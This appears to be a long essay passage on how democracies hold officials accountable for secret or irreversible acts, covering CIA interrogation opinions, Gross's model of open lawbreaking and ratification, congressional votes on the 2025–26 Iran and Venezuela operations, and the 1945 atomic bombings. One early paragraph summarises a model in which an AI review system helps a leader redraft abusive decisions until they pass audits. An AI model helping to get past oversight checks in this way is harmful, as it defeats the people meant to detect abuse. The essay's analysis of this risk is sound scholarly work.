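Punishment for the interrogations was similarly rare. *What the Inspector General Found* (Mariner, 2009) reports that the government released the inspector general's review and appointed a prosecutor on the same day in August 2009, seven years after the Justice Department's opinion. The investigation ended in 2012 without charges. One contractor did go to trial, accused of severely beating an Afghan prisoner who died in June 2003, and a jury convicted him in 2006. A CIA report called this the first prosecution of a civilian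 for abuses in the Afghan and Iraq conflicts. He had no authority to interrogate anyone, so he could not use the legal opinion as a defense. The officials who sought the opinion's protection seem to have judged its value correctly.

In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) models a similar problem in governments that use AI to administer the law. A leader who wants to turn an agency against his opponents weighs the gain against the risk that others will detect, challenge or reverse what he does. In an ordinary bureaucracy he needs many officials to bend the rules, and any of them may refuse or leak. An AI review system could instead process the cases and help him redraft the justifications until they pass. Peterson argues that once openly illegal acts have become too risky, reforms that combine more auditing with more standardized rules can make abuse easier, because insiders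 learn exactly what will get through. The argument is theoretical, but the CIA did something comparable with human lawyers.

### Where the threat fails

Leaders who are about to leave office have little to fear from voters. The economist Robert Barro, whose 1973 model Ferejohn adapted, assumed that everyone knows when a politician's last term will be. Voters cannot control him in that term, so they have no reason to elect him to it. He can foresee this, so he has no reason to behave well in the term before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier term. Ferejohn avoids this problem by imagining parties that last indefinitely and discipline their own members. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler suggested making officials forfeit a pension for misconduct.

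Neither remedy would do much to restrain a president in his final weeks. In December 1992, after losing the election, George H. W. Bush pardoned Caspar Weinberger, a former defence secretary, twelve days before Weinberger was due to stand trial on charges of lying about secret arms sales to Iran. Nobody could revoke the pardon. Courts may be able to punish a former leader when voters cannot, but in 2024 the United States Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts.

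Other leaders expect a verdict but believe it will be favourable. Robert Kennedy, who warned about Pearl Harbor, also argued that it would be better for "our children and grandchildren" to eliminate the Soviet threat at once. If the official in the example thinks there is only one chance in three that exposure will bring punishment rather than gratitude, the expected sanction after ten years falls from 174 to 58. Sincere officials can be harder to deter than cynical ones, because they count the benefit to the country as part of their gain. Electing people with better judgement would be safer, but campaigns reveal little about how a candidate will behave when he is sure he is right and nobody is watching.

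A stronger threat of exposure does not always help, either. In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole show that officials who must face re-election may pander to public opinion and give too little weight to the welfare of minorities. The prospect of exposure encourages officials to take an irreversible action if they expect the public to applaud it.

Success can also change how an official is judged. The voters in Ferejohn's model reward a good result whether the officeholder earned it or was lucky. If the official in the example is 80 per cent sure that his plan will work, and expects punishment only if it fails, the expected sanction after ten years is about 35. Overconfidence lowers it further. A plan with a one-in-five chance of permanent disaster may therefore seem acceptable to the official, although the people who would live with the disaster might disagree.

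Finally, sanctions are limited in size. A democracy can take away an official's job, reputation and freedom, but an irreversible act can do far more harm than any one person has to lose. In the example, with a ten-year delay, the threat cannot deter anyone who values the act at more than 174. Even certain and immediate exposure would raise that figure only to 1,000. An official who believes he is saving his country from defeat, or who stands to gain lasting power, may value the act at many times that amount. If the act also puts him beyond the reach of everyone who could punish him, the expected sanction is zero, however severe the law.

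## Whether approval given afterwards can make an act legitimate

Officials who act without authority sometimes seek approval afterwards from the public, a legislature or a court. Such approval is called ratification. If ratification can make an act legitimate, even a secret and irreversible act might eventually become legitimate, although nobody outside a small group could object in time.

### From Locke to Lincoln

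John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) makes the classic argument for letting rulers act first. Because a legislature cannot foresee every emergency and may be too slow to deal with one, Locke gave the executive a "prerogative", the power of "doing publick good without a Rule" and sometimes even against the law. *Chaos and Rules* (Gross 2003) points out that this left the public little to do afterwards. Locke assumed that people had already consented, in general terms, to any use of prerogative for their own good. If a ruler abused it, no judge on earth could help them, and their only remedy was to revolt.

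Thomas Jefferson thought the public should approve each act separately. In 1803 he bought the Louisiana territory from France, although he believed the constitution gave the federal government no power to do so. Gross notes that he admitted this only privately. In a letter, Jefferson compared himself to a guardian who invests a child's money in a neighbouring piece of land and later tells the child, "you may disavow me". The comparison works because the child can still refuse the land and leave the guardian to deal with the consequences. A guardian could not make the same offer after doing something irreversible, such as burning down the child's house to keep thieves out.

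Officials who relied on later approval took a risk. During an undeclared naval war with France, Captain George Little seized a Danish ship on its way from a French port. President Adams had ordered such seizures, but Congress had authorized them only for ships sailing to French ports. The Supreme Court held Little personally liable in 1804, and Congress repaid him three years later. In 1815, a judge fined General Andrew Jackson $1,000 for defying a court order in New Orleans, and Jackson waited twenty-nine years for a refund.

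Abraham Lincoln asked Congress to approve much larger measures after he had taken them. When Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter in April 1861, he summoned Congress for 4 July and acted without it for the eleven weeks in between. He enlarged the army and navy, blockaded Southern ports and let commanders hold suspects without bringing them before a judge. He then told Congress that he had taken these measures, "whether strictly legal or not", out of public necessity, and that he trusted it to ratify them. On 6 August Congress approved his orders concerning the armed forces and the militia, in a clause added to a bill on soldiers' pay. A wider law in 1863 protected officials from lawsuits.

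This is probably the best precedent for ratification. Lincoln had taken the main measures in public, and Congress could have discharged the soldiers or lifted the blockade. But its choice was narrower than it would have been in April. The armies had fought their first major battle, at Bull Run, two weeks before the vote, and most members from the seceding states had left. Anyone who voted against the clause was also voting against the soldiers' pay.

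Lincoln did not always think he needed approval. In 1864 he wrote that measures which were otherwise unconstitutional "might become lawful" if they were indispensable to preserving the nation. On that view, necessity makes such measures lawful without Congress's approval. Gross observes that later presidents have preferred this version because it lets them say they acted legally.

### Breaking the law openly

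Gross wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He thought that democracies usually respond to emergencies in one of two unsatisfactory ways. Some insist that the ordinary law is sufficient, which officials ignore in a real crisis. Others stretch the law to fit, and the stretched law outlasts the crisis. As an alternative he proposed the "extra-legal measures" model. His example is a prisoner who has planted a bomb in a shopping mall, and police who are certain that only torture will make her reveal where. The model has five steps:

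1. The law stays as it is. Torture remains illegal, with no exception for emergencies.
2. An official who sees no other way to prevent a catastrophe breaks the law for the public good.
3. He openly admits what he did and gives his reasons.
4. The public decides what to do about it, either directly or through its representatives. It can punish him through prosecution, lawsuits, impeachment or an election. It can also ratify what he did, for instance by passing an indemnity law or re-electing him after a campaign in which the act was a major issue.
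5. Because officials cannot be sure of the verdict beforehand, they break the law only when the stakes seem high enough to justify the risk.

Gross separates what an official should do from whether any available choice is free of serious wrongdoing. He may make the right choice and still have done wrong. Ratification by the public may therefore excuse the official without making the act lawful, and his victims may still be able to claim compensation. If the public makes no decision, he remains liable to punishment.

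The third step depends on prompt disclosure. Gross quotes the scholar Lucius Wilmerding, who wrote that the reasons for an illegal act "ought to be stated immediately to Congress", but elsewhere expects officials to explain themselves after the crisis is over. The difference hardly matters when the crisis is a bomb in a shopping mall, which may last an afternoon. But in a secret weapons programme, the officials who owe the explanation may also decide when the crisis has ended, and they could postpone explaining themselves for decades. Gross acknowledges in a footnote, citing the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, that nothing in the model prevents officials from overriding the duty to disclose as well.

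The last two steps assume that the public is free to refuse approval and that officials cannot count on getting it. Gross admits that federal officials can nearly count on it when they are sued, since they may in principle have to pay damages themselves but can almost always rely on the government to pay. Another critic, Henry Monaghan, argues that politics "almost invariably will sustain popular presidential conduct", even when it sacrifices an individual or a minority.

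Others object to the lawbreaking itself. The Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis warned in 1928 that a government which breaks the law "breeds contempt for law", and breaking it openly might set a more damaging example. The model also puts no limit on what the public may ratify. Gross accepts this but replies, following the judge Learned Hand, that no constitution can save liberty once people stop caring about it. That may be true, but it does little to protect a minority whose liberty the majority is willing to sacrifice.

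The model can still work when an act is irreversible. The police cannot undo torture, but the public can still refuse to excuse whoever ordered it. The public loses only the power to reject the act itself, which Jefferson offered it. The model fails if the act leaves nobody able to punish the official.

Westbrook (2019), in *Legality and Morality in International Law*, applies the model to international law, with other governments as the public that judges the act. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airfield in April 2017 after a chemical attack on civilians, and struck Syria again with Britain and France a year later. Most international lawyers thought the strikes illegal. Yet ten states endorsed the first strike at the United Nations Security Council the next day, and only Iran, Syria and Russia expressly condemned it as unlawful. Westbrook concludes that governments can excuse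 an illegal act without changing the law. But Britain insisted that the second strikes were lawful, so it never made the admission that Gross requires. All three attackers could also veto any Security Council resolution against them, so other governments could disapprove but had little power to punish them.

### Authority and vindication

*Necessary but Illegitimate* (Mokrosinska 2022) uses the philosopher David Owen's distinction between authority and vindication to clarify what later approval can achieve. An official has authority for an act if somebody could give reasons beforehand that justify it independently of the act itself. Vindication is weaker and applies when nobody could have given such reasons but the community, all things considered, does not regret the act afterwards. Owen stresses that vindication does not make the act right in retrospect. It describes a familiar reaction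 to politicians with dirty hands, in which people think a leader acted wrongly but are still glad that he did it.

Mokrosinska argues that necessity can only vindicate rule-breaking, not authorize it. A rule that authorized officials to break other rules in exceptional cases would have to specify those cases, and a case that fits a rule is no longer an exception. As in her earlier work, she denies that deep secrets can have democratic authority. One of her examples is Poland's part in the CIA's secret prisons between 2002 and 2004, which also violated the prisoners' human rights.

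Suppose two leaders each secretly take the same gamble, with an 80% chance of saving the country and a 20% chance of ruining it. One succeeds and the community has no regrets, while the other fails. Both had the same reasons and imposed the same risk on everyone else, but only the first can claim to be vindicated. Vindication therefore mainly reflects how the gamble turned out. It does not settle whether anyone should have been allowed to take it, and the first leader's success gives a third leader no authority to take it again.

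Approval also means less when voters cannot refuse. If they could remove a leader or reverse a policy and choose not to, that is some evidence that they accept it. When they can do neither, their lack of regret may only mean that they have grown used to the outcome without ever having agreed to it.

A defender of the act could reply that vindication depends on reasons, not votes. A country that an irreversible act has saved from destruction may have no reason to regret it, whether or not anyone could have refused approval. This seems right, so irreversible acts can be vindicated, but that does not give the public control over them. Someone also has to work out whether the community has reason to regret the act, and by then the act has changed the evidence, the people who judge it and their feelings about it.

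### How a completed act shapes the verdict

People judging a completed act can see what followed it but not what would have happened without it. A city that closes a street to traffic can reopen it and compare the results, but nobody can find out whether the Union would have survived if Lincoln had waited for Congress in 1861. The public has to rely on estimates, and for a secret act the best-informed estimates usually come from the officials who ordered it. These officials know which alternatives they rejected, and they have a motive to describe them as hopeless.

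The act may also change who is there to judge it. Suppose an act benefits 40 members of a community of 100 and harms the other 60. If everyone voted beforehand according to their own interests, they would reject it by 60 to 40. But if the act kills or drives out 25 of the people it harms, the remaining members will approve it by 40 to 35, although nobody has changed their mind. Foreigners never have a vote, even when they suffer most of the harm.

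Some people do change their minds. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin tested whether people judge a change more favorably once it takes effect. She ran three field studies around changes with known starting dates, so she could compare attitudes just before and just after.

The first study concerned San Francisco's 2014 ban on plastic water bottles. Laurin recruited residents through Facebook. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, 29 people answered before the ban took effect and 50 others answered in the following week. The second group viewed the ban more positively.

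In the second study, smokers in Ontario estimated how much of their smoking they did in places where a 2015 law would soon forbid it, such as parks and restaurant patios. Laurin then questioned 127 of them again two days before the law took effect and another 121 two days after. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that only the second group remembered doing less of their smoking in those places than they had first estimated, which made the law seem less of a loss.

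In the third study, Laurin surveyed 621 Americans about Donald Trump in early December 2016, in mid-January 2017 and in the three days after his inauguration. After he took office, nearly twice as many people had become more positive about him as had become more negative. The pattern held among people who had preferred another candidate and among those who said they had learned nothing new about him, so it is hard to explain as a reasonable response to new information.

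These studies give only limited support to a claim about secret acts of state. The first was very small, the second measured memory rather than approval, and all three recorded effects over days or weeks, which may not last. People also knew in advance that each change was coming. The effect also varies in strength. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing* reports that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court recognized them in 1973, but that attitudes shifted less after its decision on same-sex marriage.

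Laurin's earlier research may be more relevant to irreversible acts. She found that people rationalize situations they feel stuck with, including ones they cannot physically escape. If that also applies to government decisions, people will tend to judge an act most generously when they cannot undo it.

### Three American operations

The three recent American military operations below show how free a legislature is in practice to refuse approval afterwards. The government announced each one within hours, so late disclosure was not the problem. They fit Gross's model only partly, because the president claimed constitutional authority for them and did not admit to breaking the law.

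Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. He must withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress has authorized the war, though he can take another 30 days to do so safely. The law also lets Congress order an earlier withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president cannot veto. But Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, explains that a 1983 Supreme Court decision on a different statute probably makes this power unconstitutional.

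Congress can instead pass a joint resolution, which has the force of law but needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. If all 100 senators vote, a president needs the support of only 34 to continue. PolitiFact notes that no war powers resolution has ever overcome a veto.

| Operation | When Congress heard | Vote on stopping it | Result (votes to stop it first) |
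|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of Iranian nuclear sites, 21 June 2025 | Mostly after the aircraft had left Iran | Senate, 27 June 2025 | Rejected, 47–53 |
| Raid to seize Venezuela's president, 3 January 2026 | After the raid had begun | Senate, 14 January | Blocked, 50–51 |
| | | House, 22 January | Failed, 215–215 |
| War with Iran, from 28 February 2026 | Formal letter, 2 March | Senate, 4 March | Rejected, 47–53 |
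| | | House, 16 April | Rejected, 213–214 |
| | | Senate, 30 April | Rejected, 47–50 |
| | | House, 3 June | Adopted, 215–208 |
| | | Senate, 23 June | Adopted, 50–48 |
| | | House, late July | Adopted, 214–208 |
| | | Senate, late July | Blocked, 47–49 |
| | | House, 15 September | Adopted, 220–204 |
| | | Senate, 24 September | Rejected, 49–50 |
| | | Senate, 19 November | Rejected, 48–51 |

The bombing of June 2025 took one night. By the time the Senate voted six days later, a ceasefire had ended the fighting, so the vote could affect only future attacks.

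American forces raided Venezuela, captured Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York for trial. Five Republicans helped the Senate advance a resolution against further military action, but two then changed sides. DeCamp (2026), in *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*, recalls that Vice President JD Vance cast the tie-breaking vote that killed the resolution, which would not have returned Maduro to Caracas even if it had passed.

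The war with Iran lasted long enough for Congress to respond while it was still going on. CBS News reports that President Trump's letter of 2 March started the 60-day clock, which ran out on 1 May. The Senate's first vote went mostly along party lines, according to JURIST's *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran* (2026), and the House rejected a similar measure the next day. NTD's *House Votes Down Iran War Powers Resolution* (2026) describes the same division in April, when the House came within one vote of a tie.

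After that vote, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, predicted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the count would change once the 60 days were over. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Rejects War Powers Bid as Iran Conflict Hits 60 Days* (2026) reports that the Senate still refused to act on the eve of the deadline. The deadline passed without authorization, and the count then changed, as Mast had predicted, when some Republicans switched their votes.

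By 23 June, 115 days after the war began, both chambers of Congress had voted to end it. But they used a concurrent resolution, which did not bind the president, and *Senate approves House-passed Iran war powers resolution in largely symbolic move* (Jewish Insider, 2026) attributes the Senate result to Republican absences. The fighting had largely paused by then, but Trump resumed the strikes in July. When the two chambers voted again later that month, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported twelve consecutive days of bombing.

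The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers* links the Republicans' heavy losses in the midterm elections on 3 November largely to frustration with the war. Sixteen days after the elections, the outgoing Senate backed the president again. IANS's *US Senate rejects Iran war-powers bid in first vote since midterms* (2026) counts this as the Senate's fifteenth vote on the war, which one senator said had cost at least $47 billion and killed 23 Americans. The new Democratic majority takes over in January 2027, about ten months after the first attack, and some of its members have promised to oppose any budget that pays for offensive operations in Iran.

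So Americans did not simply come to accept the war once it had become a fact. Its costs continued, and voters could see them in the price of food and fuel. A raid that ends in one night gives voters much less to resent, and Laurin's findings may apply better to that kind of act.

Defenders argue that these operations needed speed and surprise. Iran could have moved equipment out of a nuclear site if Congress had debated bombing it, and Maduro would have gone into hiding if Congress had debated seizing him. After the raid, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the government could not announce that kind of mission to Congress in advance. Mast defended the Iran war as a response to an "imminent threat", and Senator Tim Sheehy called it "a war of necessity".

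The need for surprise is a good reason to hide the time and place of a first strike, but a weaker reason not to ask Congress about a war at all. Congress authorized force against Iraq in October 2002, five months before the invasion, and nobody had to reveal a date. Nor does the need for surprise justify continuing a war without authorization after the sixtieth day.

By June, Republicans were making a different argument, warning that a vote for withdrawal would signal to Iran that it need not compromise, Jewish Insider reports. This may well be true, but it applies for as long as the fighting or the negotiations last. If Congress always accepted it, members could refuse approval only after both had ended, when there was nothing left to stop.

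In Gross's model, an official remains liable if the public decides nothing. American practice has come close to reversing this. Anderson explains that government lawyers cite a long history of military operations that Congress did little to resist as evidence that the president has the power to order more. Each operation that Congress fails to oppose strengthens the legal case for the next one. Anderson thinks the votes against the Iran war could weaken that case and might make courts more willing to hear a challenge, even though the resolution had no legal force.

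## First use of a weapon: the atomic bombings of 1945 and what later accountability achieved

Members of Congress could at least argue about the Iran war while it was going on. In 1945, hardly anyone in Congress knew the country was building an atomic bomb until it had used one. More than eighty years have passed since the bombings, long enough to see what later accountability achieved.

### Seven members of Congress

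The War Department paid for the first years of the Manhattan Project with money Congress had granted for other purposes. By 1944 it needed new funds, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the scientist Vannevar Bush told a few leaders of Congress what the money was for. Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, names seven: House Speaker Sam Rayburn, the party leaders in both chambers, and the two senior members of the Senate subcommittee on military spending.

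These leaders promised the money and agreed to discourage questions from their colleagues. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the journalist Catie Edmondson says Congress approved $800 million in 1944 under the heading "expediting production". She read the debates on the bill and found nobody who questioned the item. Rayburn later recalled seeing one of the seven with a reporter who had apparently just learned the secret. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter did not write about it.

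Other members of Congress could tell that the army was hiding something. By February 1945 the project employed about 120,000 people, and congressmen were hearing about it from constituents. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Stimson's deputy Patterson (1945) warned him of "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. Albert Engel, a Republican from Michigan, said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson suggested showing Engel roughly what the project had spent on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being". Stimson had already persuaded another suspicious legislator, Senator Harry Truman, to drop his own inquiry.

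Most members of Congress, then, knew that something was being kept secret but not that it was a bomb. The seven who did know had agreed to fund it, but nobody asked them to decide how to use it. Meanwhile, Soviet spies had penetrated the project.

Officials expected to answer to Congress eventually, but this pushed them towards finishing the weapon, and arguably towards using it, rather than making them more cautious. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the war economy, warned President Roosevelt that the project would face relentless investigation if it failed. The best protection against this was a bomb that worked, preferably one that helped to win the war.

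### Dissent inside the secret

Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and Truman became president knowing almost nothing about the bomb. He received his first full briefing on 25 April, from Stimson and General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. Groves came in by a back door so that reporters would not see him, according to Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005). In his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), Groves estimated that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. The briefing papers also include the line "The target is and was always expected to be Japan."

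Stimson then chaired the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists that advised on the bomb and included no sitting member of Congress. On 31 May it agreed that the best target would be an important war factory surrounded by workers' houses. Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* quotes the committee's recommendation of 21 June that the United States use the bomb "at the earliest opportunity" and "without warning".

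Several people who knew the secret objected. In June a group of Chicago scientists led by the physicist James Franck opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island. The Franck Report predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration. It argued that only international control could prevent one, and that a surprise attack would make such control much harder. But on 16 June four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, told Stimson that they favoured early military use, although they wanted the government to inform its main allies first.

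On 27 June Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, recommended giving Japan some warning, so that the United States would keep its reputation as a "great humanitarian nation". In July the physicist Leo Szilard collected about 68 signatures from project scientists on a petition to President Truman. The petition, which Truman never saw, asked him to publish detailed surrender terms before using the bomb, but did not rule out its use.

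Concern about later judgement had some effect on senior officials. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, worried in May about the "opprobrium" that careless use of the bomb might bring, and Stimson feared that bombing cities would damage the country's reputation. Stimson persuaded Truman to remove Kyoto, Japan's old capital, from the list of targets. This probably saved many thousands of lives there, but the planners replaced Kyoto with Nagasaki.

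The scientists had no such access. Because the project was secret, they could not publish their arguments or take them to Engel without risking prosecution. Their main objection was about what would happen after the war, but the officials who read it were mostly trying to end the war.

### From the order to the surrender

Groves drafted the order to use the bomb, and Stimson approved it on 25 July, nine days after a successful test in New Mexico. It directed the air force to attack one of four cities as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August. The *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* (1945) also allowed the air force to drop later bombs without further permission: "Additional bombs will be delivered on the above targets as soon as made ready".

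Truman approved all this only informally. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* quotes Groves, who later described the president's role as "a decision not to upset the existing plans". When Truman wrote "release when ready" on 31 July, he was referring to the public statement about the bomb, not to its use, according to the Truman Library Institute's *The Bombing of Hiroshima*. Congress had no formal say in the decision, but under a secret agreement of 1943 the United States needed Britain's consent to use the bomb, which Britain gave in early July.

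An American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, and the White House announced it the same day. When a second aircraft bombed Nagasaki on 9 August, the public had known about the weapon for less than three days. Congress had not had time to meet, let alone debate whether to use it again.

On 10 August, Groves reported in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* (1945) that another bomb might be ready on 17 or 18 August. Marshall replied that nobody was to drop it "without express authority from the President". The same day, Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people "too horrible" and disliked killing "all those kids".

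Japan had just offered to surrender if it could keep its emperor, so Truman also had a practical reason to pause. He had not ruled out a third bomb. National Geographic (2020) reports that on 14 August, hours before he heard of Japan's final surrender, he told a British diplomat that he had "no alternative" but to order one. Still, his instruction replaced a standing permission with a separate decision each time. If it had applied from the start, the air force would have had to ask him before bombing Nagasaki.

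Estimates of the dead differ by a factor of almost two, according to *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (Wellerstein, 2020). American officials in the 1940s estimated about 110,000 deaths, 70,000 in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki. In the 1970s, Japanese and other scientists estimated about 210,000, with 140,000 in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki. The estimates depend largely on how many people are assumed to have been in each city that day. The later one includes groups that the earlier one missed, such as commuters and Korean forced labourers. Wellerstein sees no good reason to average the two.

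### Neither correction nor punishment

Japan rebuilt both cities, but that could not undo the bombings' main effect, the deaths. The bombings also permanently ended doubt about whether such a weapon would work, although the United States kept a monopoly on it until 1949.

Nobody punished the officials responsible for the bombings. Congress held no inquiry into the decision, no American court heard a case about it, and voters elected Truman to a full term in 1948. In a case brought by survivors, a Tokyo court ruled in 1963 that the bombings had violated international law. It awarded the survivors nothing, partly because Japan had given up its citizens' claims in the peace treaty of 1951.

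Truman was still subject to impeachment and election after the bombings, and the public knew what he had done. Americans could have punished him, but most of them approved, so irreversibility does not explain why he went unpunished. The people with the best reason to object were Japanese and could not vote in American elections.

Some Americans objected. In 1946 the Federal Council of Churches declared itself "deeply penitent for the irresponsible use already made of the atomic bomb", according to Skeptic. When Oppenheimer told Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands, Truman told an aide that he never wanted to see Oppenheimer again. In later life, Truman publicly maintained that the choice was between the bomb and half a million casualties, and said "I've never lost any sleep over it since", according to Notre Dame Magazine's *A Momentous Rush to Judgment*.

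### A verdict on incomplete evidence

The public learned of the bombings almost at once, but the deliberations behind them and much of the other evidence needed to judge them came out over decades.

| Evidence | When it was new | When the public could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Franck Report | June 1945 | 1946 |
| Truman's diary from the Potsdam conference | July 1945 | About 1980 |
| Army intelligence study of whether Japan would have surrendered anyway | April 1946 | After its discovery in 1989 |
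| Complete American summaries of Japan's decoded diplomatic messages, 1942–45 | During the war | Early 1990s |

Meanwhile, officials who had helped to make the decision supplied the standard account of it. Stimson, troubled by criticism of the bombings, answered it in *Harper's Magazine* in 1947. McGeorge Bundy, the adviser who would favour a surprise air strike on Cuba fifteen years later, helped him write the article. Stimson wrote that an invasion of Japan might have caused more than a million American casualties. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Truman Wasn't the Decider* (2025) traces the common view of the decision largely to this article. Historians still argue about how far such figures exceeded the estimates that officials saw in 1945.

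The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a government study that interviewed Japanese leaders after the war, concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs, an invasion or a Soviet attack. ZNetwork's *The Atomic Bombings Did Not Save Lives or End the War* calls the survey authoritative, but the historians Barton Bernstein and Robert Newman have argued that the interviews do not support such a confident conclusion. The army intelligence study found that Japan would almost certainly have surrendered when the Soviet Union entered the war, which it did on 8 August.

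Truman's diary also complicated his account. The historian Robert Messer points out that Truman had concluded by July 1945 that Japan was about to surrender, although he later defended the bombings as the only way to avoid an invasion. Messer does not think this settles why Truman used the bomb, and Truman may have been wrong about Japan. But voters did not know about the diary in 1948, so they could not ask him about it.

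American public approval of the atomic bombings has fallen substantially since 1945. Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) reports a 1945 Gallup poll in which 85 per cent approved. In another poll that year, nearly a quarter wished that the country had dropped many more bombs before Japan could surrender. Approval was 53 per cent in 1990 and stayed between 53 and 59 per cent until 2005. In Pew's survey of June 2025, 35 per cent said the bombings were justified, 31 per cent said they were not and a third were not sure.

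That last result exaggerates the recent decline, because Pew did not offer "not sure" as an answer in 2015, when 56 per cent called the bombings justified. It is also unclear how much the new evidence has changed people's minds. In 2025, 48 per cent of Americans aged 65 or over thought the bombings justified, compared with 27 per cent of those under 30, so part of the change may have come from younger people replacing older ones. Everyone who had taken the decision had died by the time opinion was evenly divided.

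### What the government learned

Later accountability had more influence on what the government did next. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the production and custody of nuclear weapons to a civilian commission. The armed forces could get a weapon only if the president ordered the commission to deliver it. Congress also created a joint committee with a legal right to information about the commission's work. This was a large improvement on wartime oversight, when seven members of Congress were told about the bomb project and its funding appeared as a vague line in the budget.

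The armed forces repeatedly asked Truman for custody of nuclear weapons, and he mostly refused. In 1948 he said the bomb "is used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people", and that the country should not treat it as an ordinary military weapon. By the end of his presidency he had transferred only nine complete weapons to the military, according to The President and the Bomb. A September 1948 policy paper was the first to state in writing that the decision to use nuclear weapons belonged to the president.

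These reforms settled which part of the executive would decide, but they did not require it to consult anyone else. The joint committee could ask about the weapons but had no vote on using them. Britain lost its veto in 1948, so in that respect a president could act more freely than in 1945. A president still needs nobody's consent to order a nuclear attack. Civilian custody did not last. When Eisenhower left office in January 1961, the armed forces held about 90 per cent of a stockpile of more than 18,000 weapons. Officials had learned from 1945, but they feared a sudden Soviet attack and came to think speed was more important.

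### The nuclear taboo

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this partly to a widespread belief that using nuclear weapons first is morally wrong. She argues that this belief has restrained leaders even when the weapons might have been useful. Fear of retaliation is a weaker explanation for restraint in wars against countries that had no nuclear weapons, including North Vietnam and Iraq. Some leaders resented the restraint. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, told colleagues that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo.

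If Tannenwald is right, revulsion at the bombings of 1945 has helped protect other cities since, and this would be the most valuable result of judging the bombings afterwards. Survey experiments suggest that the revulsion is weaker than her account implies, at least among Americans.

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino ran the first of these experiments, published in 2013 as *Atomic Aversion*. They gave Americans an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria and the United States could destroy the laboratory with either conventional or nuclear missiles. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear attack. When the conventional missiles' chance of success was only 45 per cent, just over half preferred the nuclear attack.

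Sagan and Valentino then recreated the choice of 1945 in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). Respondents read about a war that began with an Iranian attack on an American ship and had reached a stalemate. The president could continue the invasion, which was expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56 per cent preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent preferred it when it would kill 2 million.

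More people were willing to accept a nuclear attack than to choose one. In the Syrian scenario, when the two kinds of missile were equally effective, nearly half of respondents said they would approve if the government had used the nuclear one, more than twice the share that preferred it. In the Iranian scenario, about 60 per cent would have approved of killing 2 million people. A president could therefore expect more support after launching an attack than if he had asked the public beforehand, even before people began to rationalize what he had done.

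The wars were hypothetical, and the respondents did not see the results. A real attack would produce photographs and survivors, which might change opinions quickly. Tannenwald's theory also concerns leaders and governments more than ordinary citizens, and leaders may hold the norm more strongly. But if leaders refrain mainly because they expect voters to condemn them, the experiments suggest that they overestimate the backlash. Such restraint would last only until a leader correctly guessed how voters would react.

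### Compensation

The United States has compensated some of the people its weapons harmed, but it has paid survivors of the atomic bombings nothing for the attacks. Japan's government pays for their medical care. President Obama did not apologize when he visited Hiroshima in 2016.

In the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, Congress apologized to Americans whom nuclear testing had made ill. The law paid $50,000 each to "downwinders", people who had lived in certain areas exposed to fallout from the Nevada tests and later developed particular diseases. People who had taken part in a test on site could receive $75,000, according to *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*. The Justice Department's *Awards to Date* (2025) lists 27,308 successful downwinder claims under the old rules, worth about $1.37 billion.

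The original law left out people who lived near the first nuclear test, the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The army had not warned them. The compensation programme expired in June 2024, before they had received anything. Congress revived and extended it in July 2025 as part of a large tax and spending bill that passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50 (Kimball, 2025, *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*).

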